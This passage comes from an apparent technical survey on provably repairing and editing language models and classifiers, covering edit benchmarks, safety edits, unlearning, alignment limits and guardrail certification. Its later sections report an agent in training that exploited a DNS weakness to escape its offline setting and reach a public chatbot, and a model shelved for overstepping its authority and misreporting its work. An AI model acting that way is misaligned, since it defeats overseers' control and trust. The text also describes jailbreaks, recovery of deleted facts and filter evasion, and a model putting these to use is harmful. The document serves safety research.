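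| Test similar inputs that the solver or editor never used | A fix that works only for the listed wording |
| Let the model generate freely | An answer that starts correctly and then goes wrong |
| Test general ability, and repeat after more edits | Damage that builds up, and earlier edits that stop working |
| Draw new inputs at random and calculate a bound | A failure rate too low for a small test to reveal |

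Classifiers can skip the third check, since they don't generate text.

### Rerunning the repair set on the deployed system

A rerun proves a point guarantee only for the exact computation it repeats. Solvers usually work with 64-bit numbers, but many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If a repair gives the wanted token a logit of 20.05 and its competitor 19.95, the margin is 0.1, as FORGE requires, but both logits round to 20 and the winner depends on how the software breaks ties. A margin above 0.125 would prevent this tie, but between 32 and 64 the spacing doubles to 0.25.

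Computing the final logits in 32-bit numbers avoids these ties. Rounding in the earlier layers still changes the feature vectors, so the solver should use feature vectors taken from the deployed system.

Saving the repaired weights in bfloat16 can also erase part of the repair. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that changes by less than 0.00006 rounds back to its old value. A QP that minimizes the sum of squared changes tends to make many tiny changes, so its repairs are more vulnerable to rounding than those of an LP that changes a few weights by larger amounts.

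Quantization, which stores weights in very few bits to save memory, causes larger errors. Four bits allow 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −0.075 to 0.075, they are 0.01 apart, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.005. With 4,096 features that are each 1 or −1, rounding two rows of the output layer could change one token's lead over another by up to 41. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the typical change is about 0.26, which is more than FORGE's margin. It is safer to quantize the earlier layers first, then solve for the output layer using the quantized model's feature vectors and keep that layer in a more precise format.

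The same weights can give different results when a server processes several prompts together, because the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In bfloat16, adding 0.05 to 16 twice gives 16, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 16.125. Hardware usually adds in 32-bit numbers, so real differences are much smaller, but they can still reverse a close decision. A repairer should rerun the set at several batch sizes and record the smallest margin for each input. If one prompt's margin varies by 0.05, that variation can use up half of a required margin of 0.1, leaving little to absorb other changes.

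### Testing similar inputs

A fix can succeed on every listed prompt when they are rerun, yet fail on all paraphrases of those prompts. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues published a comparison of editors that includes these results for GPT2-XL on CounterFact.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.00 | 3.42 | 100.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.25 | 58.34 | 77.56 |
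| ROME | 99.35 | 46.71 | 95.91 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.12 | 62.58 | 98.58 |
| GRACE | 99.57 | 3.77 | 98.59 |
| SERAC | 77.17 | 28.94 | 82.12 |
| SERAC with extra training | 99.49 | 83.78 | 88.56 |

GRACE and AlphaEdit are almost equal on reliability and locality, but GRACE's generality is only 0.35 points above the unedited model's. On the three other models in the comparison, GRACE's generality is within 0.04 points of the unedited score. The paraphrases were probably outside the radius of nearly every key GRACE had stored.

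A target token counts toward the reliability column only if the model ranks it first, but toward the generality and locality columns if it ranks anywhere in the top five. AlphaEdit's generality score of 62.58 is therefore probably higher than the percentage of paraphrases to which the edited model would give the new answer.

The scores also need to be compared with those of the unedited model. On zsRE, GRACE has a generality of 27.52, barely above the unedited model's 27.41. Averages can also mislead. Chen and colleagues average the three columns, which gives GRACE 67.31 and the unedited model 34.47, even though the unedited model fails every edit. Wang and colleagues use the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, which would give GRACE 33.3, AlphaEdit 84.9 and the unedited model zero.

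The ranking also changes with the model. AlphaEdit's generality on CounterFact is 16 points higher than ROME's on GPT2-XL, but 21 points lower on GPT-J. Chen and colleagues raised SERAC's generality from 28.94 to 83.78 by adding 512 training examples from each of CounterFact, zsRE and MQuAKE. Someone choosing an editor should therefore test it on their own model, with questions like those their users ask.

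Reporting each kind of error separately makes image repairs easier to assess. RepTran's repair rate averages 74.7%, but Ishimoto and colleagues report rates from 14.4% to 68.6% on the six benchmarks where the network wrongly assigned images of various classes to one class, and from 78.0% to 95.2% on the other twelve. Some test sets contained only eight images, so a single image could change the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

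### Letting the model generate freely

Yang and colleagues varied the test conditions for 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama 3 8B to find out why edits did so much worse in realistic question answering than in earlier tests. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds one more. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and the ROME column uses a corrected version of the method.

| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
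|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, with the correct earlier tokens supplied | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Another language model grades the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The output runs to a natural stopping point | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

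The first three rows give the share of matching tokens, and the last two give the share of correct answers. Supplying the correct earlier tokens had inflated the scores by 8 to 38 points. The last change caused an even larger drop for every method except GRACE. The earlier tests had cut the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever the model wrote next. One edited model correctly began an answer about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the answer or went on to make irrelevant claims.

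Editors usually optimize the tokens of the answer, which may teach the model little about when to stop. A repair of the output layer could address this by also requiring a full stop or an end-of-text token to have the largest logit at the position after "Horacio Coppola".

The test should use the same instructions as the deployed system, as GRACE's results show. When the model edited with GRACE generated text until it stopped on its own, it answered 30.1% of the questions correctly without the instruction and none with it. The instruction changes the vector that reaches the edited layer, and the new vector probably falls outside the stored radius.

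### Testing general ability as edits accumulate

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in sequence. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate in free generation fell to 0.1% for ROME, zero for MEMIT, 2.2% for GRACE and 7.2% for WISE. FT-M did best at 22.9%, but its locality was only 0.4%. Across three models, the average success rate for the methods other than FT-M was about 3%. Yang and colleagues report it as 9.3%, but that figure includes FT-M.

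The maintainer should retest old edits along with the latest ones to catch more of this damage. When Yang and colleagues applied 100 edits with MEMIT in five groups of 20, success on the first group fell sharply as they added the later groups.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, edited Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 facts and tested its general ability on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. MEMIT's GLUE scores were near zero after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit's collapsed after 8,000. When Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied edits one at a time to the same model family, both methods failed after 2,000 edits. Claims about how many edits a method can handle are therefore hard to interpret without the batch size.

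A ruined model can still score about 50% on the usual CounterFact test, because the test only checks which of two answers is more probable under the model, and choosing at random would give the same score. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, Zhang and colleagues measured 54.0% on edit prompts, 52.7% on paraphrases and 53.6% on neighbouring subjects. On zsRE, all three scores were below 0.2%.

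#### Why the damage builds up

Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into components that each map one input direction to one output direction, scaled by a singular value. When they rebuilt the feed-forward matrices from only the largest components, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model recovered 62.6% of its original performance on GLUE tasks. Small random changes along these directions also did the most harm.

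Their method, REVIVE, takes an update from any editor and removes every part that reads from or writes to the dominant directions. With REVIVE, models kept 86.34% of their general performance on average after 10,000 edits. MEMIT's success on zsRE edit prompts was 83.45% with REVIVE and 0.08% without it. WARP instead confines its changes to dominant output directions. This might be part of why it loses general accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues studied different layers.

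Liu and colleagues instead change how MEMIT combines sequential edits. MEMIT's formula depends on past edits only through two matrices, which are running sums over the edits' keys and required changes. Their method updates these sums with each new fact and computes the weights that MEMIT would have produced by editing all the facts in one batch. It doesn't have to store the individual edits, but it must measure each required change from the original weights. The result matches batch editing exactly for one layer, or for several layers with independent targets, apart from rounding errors that can build up over many steps.

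With this method, Qwen3-8B had these scores after sequential edits from CounterFact:

| Edits | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly fell. The low locality score is harder to interpret because the table has no row for the unedited model. If locality measures agreement with the old outputs, as Liu and colleagues define it, most unrelated answers had changed after the first 1,000 edits. If it instead measures agreement with the correct answers, the score may have been low before any edits.

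Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on the size of the edited weights. As the number of edits increases, the limit grows proportionally for MEMIT, grows logarithmically for methods that protect earlier edits, and stays constant for their own method. The proof assumes that the keys and required changes stay bounded, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these can grow along with the weights near collapse. Even a constant limit wouldn't guarantee any particular output.

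Other recent papers also report results after thousands of edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes selected embeddings for short sequences of tokens and reports that the model keeps over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. The average hides a larger drop on one of these tasks, MRPC. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different edits. It presents a few correct sample answers from Llama 3 8B after 20,000 edits, but these are weak evidence about the other edits.

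Wang and colleagues build checks into the editing process. After each cycle, their system measures each side memory's error rate. If there are too many errors, it deletes the worst memory and trains a new one on the failed examples. The final evaluation needs separate prompts because the system has already trained on failures from its own checks.

### Calculating a statistical bound where no proof exists

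Suppose 3,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, *n* draws without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n* at this confidence level, so a bound of one in a million would take three million draws. One failure in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

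Thirty versions of one user's question don't count as 30 independent draws. A bound for all prompts can also be much too optimistic for a rare kind of prompt. If only 30 of the 3,000 prompts about Halden Foods are in French, zero failures among them still leaves an upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate for French prompts.

The tester also has to choose the repair before drawing the prompts. Someone who tries 20 repairs on the same 3,000 prompts and keeps the one with no failures may have picked the luckiest. Testing the chosen repair on a new sample avoids this. A grader that misses 10% of failures at random also weakens the bound, from 0.1% to about 0.11%.

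Eamaz and Soltanalian's bound for OLMoE used random passages in this way. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives high-confidence bounds on the probability that a model responds without bias to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The prompts begin with random prefixes, including mixtures of known jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's safeguards. As with any such bound, the result applies only to prefixes drawn from the chosen distribution.

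Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that receives a million such prompts a day would fail on 1,000 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each failure.

### Guarantees, tests and costs by method

The table covers methods tested on transformers. The model sizes come from the experiments described so far, and some methods may also work on larger models.

| Method | What is proved | What is measured | Largest model shown | Cost |
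|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRoViT | The label of every listed image | Drawdown and generalization | ViT-L/32 | 261 seconds for 700 images from 14 classes; 42 hours for 2,000 images from 400 classes |
| WARP | The margin on every listed text, and a radius around its feature vector | Accuracy on ordinary texts and unseen attacks | BERT | 9 to 77 seconds |
| PREPARED | Labels over small boxes around sentence embeddings | Ordinary accuracy | A 12-layer sentiment classifier | 981 seconds for 66 sentences |
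| FORGE with the QP | The safe token beats the listed toxic tokens, if the output matrix is separate | Toxicity, bias and perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B | 17 solver runs for nine GPT-2 prompts |
| CertiPatch | Every answer in a finite family of prompts, by running them all | Changes to other text | Pythia-410M | Training, plus a run for every prompt in the family |
| RepTran | Nothing | Repair and break rates | ViT-B/16 | 476 seconds on average |
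| ROME | The edited layer's output for the stored key | Reliability, generalization and locality | Qwen3-8B | A gradient search and one matrix update per fact |
| MEMIT | Nothing about outputs | Reliability, generalization, locality and general ability | Qwen3-8B | A gradient search per fact, then one update per layer |
| AlphaEdit | A limit on changes to the edited layer's output for preserved keys | The same as for MEMIT | Qwen3-8B | The same as for MEMIT, plus keys from 100,000 facts |
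| GRACE | Unchanged output outside every radius | Reliability, generalization and locality | Qwen3-8B | 100 gradient steps per edit; 1.32 times the running time with about 4,500 entries in a small model |
| HoReN | Unchanged output when no key matches | Reliability, generalization and locality | Llama 3.1 8B | About 4 million stored numbers per 1,000 edits |

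## Using guaranteed repair on safety failures of deployed language models

Developers have more reason to want a guarantee for safety failures than for wrong facts. A failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable when the model names the wrong chief executive, but it is harder to accept when the model gives out a private address or explains how to carry out an attack. To get a guarantee, developers have to specify the inputs the repair covers and the outputs that are acceptable, which is much easier for some failures than for others.

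### Which failures fit a repair problem

| Failure | Condition on the output | Who could write it | Strongest guarantee a weight repair could realistically give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known prompt gets a harmful answer | The model gives a chosen refusal | The developer's safety staff | Point guarantee for the prompt |
| The model helps with a class of harmful requests | The same, for every request in the class | Policy staff, with experts on the subject | Point guarantee for the requests they list |
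| The model reveals private data | No answer to any prompt reveals the data | The person concerned, with the developer | Point guarantee for listed prompts |
| The model misreports what it did | The report matches the record of its actions | Someone who has the record | Point guarantee for recorded sessions |
| An agent exceeds its authority over many steps | Every action stays within the permissions | The user or the operator | Point guarantee for recorded steps |

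For a known prompt, the developer chooses a refusal, and the solver changes the model's weights so that each token of the refusal scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary at its position. Each of these comparisons is one inequality, so a 20-token refusal with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about two million inequalities.

The size of the margin matters because many chatbots pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of using greedy decoding. At the standard temperature of 1, a token whose logit is lower by *m* is *e*<sup>−*m*</sup> times as probable, so a margin of 0.1, as in FORGE's toxicity repairs, can leave the unwanted token 90% as probable as the safe one. To write the whole 20-token refusal at least 99% of the time, the model must give each token a probability of about 99.95%. If all 99,999 competitors were tied for second place, this would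 require a margin of about 19.

A class of requests also needs a rule for what belongs to it. Policy staff can agree that a model shouldn't help someone poison a neighbour, but they still have to decide whether the class includes requests for help with a toxicology student's homework or a crime novel.

For private data, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) sets the condition that, for every possible prompt, the probability of an answer that reveals a private item must stay below a small tolerance. This is hard to prove because it covers every prompt. If the item is Anna Berg's phone number, ordinary software can block any answer that contains the digits, whatever the prompt was and without changing the model's weights. But the software would miss the number spelled out in words.

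Users can also work out a fact that the model no longer outputs. If the model won't give Berg's home town but will still give the name and location of her children's school, a user can infer the town with two questions. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) deals with this by mapping the facts from which a user could infer the deleted one, then removing enough of them to block every path of inference to it. A repair set for private data would need the same kind of map.

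Deception is harder to specify because the same sentence can be honest or dishonest. "I ran the tests and they passed" is a lie only if the model didn't run them or they failed. A developer who has a recorded session can require an honest report at the end of it, because the prompt includes the log of the model's actions. If the alleged deception is that the model believes one thing and writes another, someone would first have to establish what it believes, which constraints on logits can't do.

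An agent's permissions change from task to task, and each action changes the input to the next step. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 50 steps could follow 10<sup>50</sup> different sequences. Software that checks every action against a list of permissions can cover all of them, provided the agent can act only through that software.

### Safety edits without a guarantee

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DINM, a model-editing method for reducing harmful answers, and SafeEdit, a benchmark for it. SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 jailbreak prompts.

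DINM needs one attack prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. It finds the layer where the internal vectors for the two answers differ most. It then trains that layer's second feed-forward matrix for a few steps to make the safe answer more probable, with a penalty for changing the model's output on a harmless question. DINM also adds a fixed instruction to the end of every user prompt.

| Measure | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, before → after | Mistral-7B, before → after |
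|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the edited attack | 44.44% → 96.02% | 41.33% → 95.41% |
| Safe answers to variations and other attacks | 43.51% → 86.74% | 47.30% → 96.84% |
| Trivia questions | 55.15 → 53.37 | 51.24 → 47.53 |
| Summarization | 22.29 → 20.22 | 16.43 → 13.01 |

The weight edit accounts for only part of DINM's safety gain. When Wang and colleagues added the instruction without changing the weights, average safety across the five tests rose from about 44% to 65% on the LLaMA model and from 46% to 72% on Mistral, which is about half of the total gain.

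The edited models also refused some harmless questions. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, they usually apologized and replied that they had no opinions. Wang and colleagues report that DINM also tends to produce repetitive text.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested DINM on six models in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* and found that repetition was a serious problem. At one fairly strong setting, unsafe answers to 50 test prompts almost disappeared, but Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 7B produced almost nothing except repeated words. They call this "pseudo-detoxification", because an answer such as "Car. Car. Car." passes a safety classifier. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers. Only Qwen2 7B avoided the problem.

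Dong and colleagues also applied ten edits in sequence and retested all ten prompts after each edit. Failures, counting both unsafe and repetitive answers, fell steadily only on Llama 2 7B. On Ministral 8B, the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2 7B got worse after more than eight edits. For most models, edits made in English gave little protection when the attacks were translated into other languages.

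*Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) introduces a later editor and adds a test for unnecessary refusals. The test compares the model's answers to harmless questions before and after the edit and scores how similar they are in meaning.

#### Deleting information

Edits meant to delete information often leave it recoverable. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), an attacker who could check a small number of guesses extracted "deleted" facts up to 89% of the time in some experiments. If an attacker can check ten candidates, the repair must therefore give at least ten other tokens larger logits than the secret token. A repairer can choose those ten tokens and express this requirement as ten linear inequalities, but the inequalities apply to only one prompt.

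*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten content also tends to return when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data that doesn't contain it.

A likely reason is that the edits leave most of the model's processing intact. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared internal vectors for the same inputs before and after unlearning, in five languages. The vectors hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a slightly larger shift for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. Repairing only the output layer would leave even more intact, because the feature vectors it receives would not change. Such a repair could stop the listed prompts from producing a secret, but anyone with the weights could restore the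 old output layer or train a new one.

The evidence on broader tendencies is similar. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in many other situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three weight edits after training failed to remove this tendency, while suppressing it as the model ran removed about a third of it. Some interventions during training worked better but reduced the model's capabilities. All three weight edits used the same set of internal directions, so edits using different directions might succeed.

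### Arguments for and against repairing known failures

Dong and colleagues' results are a good argument for using a solver. The solver would have to make all ten refusals hold at once, and output that just repeated words wouldn't meet the condition, which specifies the text of each refusal. When the developer finds an eleventh failure, the first ten stay in the program as constraints, so a later fix can't silently bring one of them back.

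Repair could also be quick. A developer who receives a report of a harmful answer can add the prompt to the repair list, solve for new weights, rerun the whole list and deploy the weights without another round of safety training. The list also records what the developer knew and fixed, with the required answer, smallest margin and weight version for each prompt.

The main objection is that people can word a harmful request in endless ways, and nobody has a method for covering all of them in a large model, as the attempts to certify regions of text showed. Repairing a model on a list of 10,000 attacks will help against people who copy those attacks, but someone who wants a harmful answer will keep rewording the request until a version gets through.

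The repair also has to constrain more than the first token of a refusal. If it only makes "Sorry" the most likely first token, the model may apologize and then answer the question. Constraining all 20 tokens prevents this for the listed prompt, unless an application supplies the start of the answer or a user gets the model to begin differently.

Some requests are harmful only in some contexts. A nurse and a person at risk of self-harm may both ask how much of a medicine is fatal. If their prompts are identical, the model computes the same probabilities for both, and no weight change can make it distinguish them. The developer has to either accept one answer for everyone or obtain more context.

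### Theoretical limits on alignment by weight change

Several papers claim that changing a model's weights can't make it completely safe. Their assumptions determine whether the claims apply to a repaired model.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved source of text. The ill-behaved source starts with a small weight α. Each sentence in a prompt that is typical of this source multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly *e*<sup>β</sup>, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. After *n* such sentences the odds are about α*e*<sup>β*n*</sup>, so the ill-behaved source takes over once *n* passes ln(1/α)/β. Their theorem gives a sufficient prompt length, in sentences, of

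(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

where ε is how far the model's behaviour score may remain from that of the ill-behaved source.

Estimates for Llama models put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 18, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the ill-behaved source has a weight α of about one in 66 million, but a prompt of four or five sentences is enough to elicit bad behaviour. Safety training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences to that length. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, the estimated threshold was three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour actually changed.

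The theorem requires that the ill-behaved source stay bad after every possible prompt and that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets. Nobody can extract such sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a separately fine-tuned model for the bad one. They also assume that the weights stay fixed while the model runs and that nothing else intervenes.

A point guarantee is compatible with this theorem, which implies only that some harmful prompt exists, possibly outside the repair set. A proof that a model answers every ten-sentence prompt safely would conflict with the theorem for the values above, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be false for that model.

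*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that training can't eliminate harmful outputs if it only makes them less probable. This limit applies to most weight repairs when the model samples from all its tokens, because softmax never gives a token zero probability. It doesn't apply under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Even with sampling, a harmful answer that remains possible can be too improbable to matter much in ordinary use.

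In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, the rate of harmful output fell as filters made more attempts to find a safe answer, then levelled off above zero. Some of the remaining harm may be labelling error, because they labelled outputs as harmful by keywords, and a refusal that mentions the forbidden subject could count as harmful.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest improvement that alignment can achieve for a given KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. This trade-off doesn't make it impossible to remove harmful answers completely. If 10% of the answers to a prompt are harmful, deleting them and scaling up the rest requires a divergence of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, compared with 2.3 if 90% are harmful. The difficulty is finding weights that delete only the harmful answers.

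### Repairing a safety classifier instead

Many developers put a separate classifier, often called a guardrail, in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. A smaller version of the same idea is a probe, which is a linear classifier that reads the language model's own internal vectors. Both are much easier to repair than the model's text. A guardrail typically computes a score between 0 and 1 from

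σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where σ is the sigmoid function, and blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The sigmoid always increases, so the score exceeds τ exactly when

**w** · **h** + *b* > ln(τ / (1 − τ))

With the encoder frozen, repairing the classifier takes one linear inequality per prompt, because it doesn't require comparing scores across a vocabulary of tokens. If the classifier blocks a prompt, ordinary software can withhold the whole answer, so the repair doesn't have to constrain each token of a refusal. The language model's weights don't change, and neither do its answers to prompts the classifier lets through.

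The published work closest to such a repair checks classifiers without changing them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three guardrail classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They enclosed the feature vectors of 10,000 toxic texts in rotated boxes like those of Casadio and colleagues, then calculated the exact lowest score in each box using the same worst-case formula as the LP for regions.

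All three classifiers failed with every kind of box, including those built from several clusters. A single box around all the vectors was bound to fail because the classifiers already gave some of the 10,000 texts scores between 0.002 and 0.070. Kezins and colleagues can't turn the other failing points into prompts, so nobody knows whether any sentence produces them.

They also fitted normal distributions to the toxic vectors and calculated that 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT scored above the usual threshold. But the classifiers caught 85, 100 and 86 of 100 toxic test texts, respectively. The certified percentages describe the fitted distributions and are a poor guide to how many real texts a classifier will catch.

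#### What a repair would add

A repairer could take the toxic texts that a classifier missed and require each to score above the threshold. Requiring the same of every point in a box adds one more inequality, given by the worst-case formula. Rotating the box multiplies **w** by a fixed matrix, so the problem remains linear.

Without harmless texts in the preservation set, the solver could raise *b* until the classifier blocked everything. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 has the same effect as raising *b* by 1.82. At the lower threshold, BERT caught all 100 toxic texts in Kezins and colleagues' test instead of 86, but it also blocked 59 of the 100 harmless ones instead of 6. GPT-2 blocked 83 of the 100 harmless texts at its own lower threshold.

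<br>

Boxes can cause the same damage. At least 44% of the harmless test texts fell inside GPT-2's single box, so a repair that guaranteed a high score throughout the box would block those texts. Llama's single box contained only 23% of new toxic texts, so a guarantee for the box would not cover the other 77%.

A point repair avoids these boxes. The output layer of the Llama classifier has 4,097 adjustable parameters, so, as with PRoViT, a repair should almost always exist for up to 4,097 prompts.

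Unlisted prompts remain a problem, and there may be no complete solution. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters outside a model can't block every harmful prompt or output. Roughly, someone can disguise a request so that the model has enough computing power to decode it but the filter doesn't. The proof applies to filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't directly rule out probes, which read the model's internal vectors. A probe could still miss harmful prompts for other reasons.

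### What laboratories did in 2026

No AI laboratory appears to have announced a provable repair of a deployed language model. OpenAI, for example, recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests instead of releasing it in October 2026 as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report didn't identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

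These two kinds of failure are the hardest in the table to write as conditions on outputs. OpenAI could have required better behaviour in each recorded test session, but users would give the model different tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company also faced a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized actions. Repair would involve the same trade-off, because the preservation set would have to include sessions in which the model was right to persist.

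In another incident, on 20 September, a different OpenAI model used a weakness in the handling of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a public chatbot. The model was an agent in training and was supposed to work offline. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Repairing the agent's weights to prevent what it did in that session would not have fixed the DNS weakness, so another agent could still have used it.

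### Who could check a certificate

If the weights are public, anyone can rerun the repair set and measure the margins. But anyone can also remove a guardrail or fine-tune the model, which may undo the repair. *BEAVER* (2025) therefore checks the model without filters. It repeatedly picks a possible answer and runs the model once to extend it, or sends it to a judge of harmfulness if it is complete. The total probability of the answers judged harmful is a lower bound on the risk, and adding the probability of the unresolved answers gives an upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also offers formal bounds on harmful output that depend on an outside judge. Such bounds don't account for harmful answers that the judge fails to flag.

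With closed weights, customers can't remove the repair, but they also can't check most of the certificate. They could send the listed prompts and read the answers, but they usually wouldn't see all the logits needed to confirm a margin, and they couldn't tell whether the company was serving the certified weights or a later version. An auditor with access to the deployed system could check both.

The auditor would also need to check what the proof leaves out. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that no procedure can decide safety for all programs, although a particular program may have a proof of safety. Such a proof assures the safety of a deployed system only under four conditions, including a sound verifier, a definition of safety that captures what people mean by it, and a match between the system in the proof and the one in use. A certificate for a model's weights could be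 valid but not cover the deployed system if the company ran the weights with a different system prompt or gave the model new tools.

Publishing the evidence is risky because a repair set for harmful requests is a list of prompts that worked on the old model, and some may still work on competitors' models. Kezins and colleagues recommend treating verification results for individual classifiers as sensitive. A company could show the list to an auditor in confidence, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor on whether it covered the right prompts.
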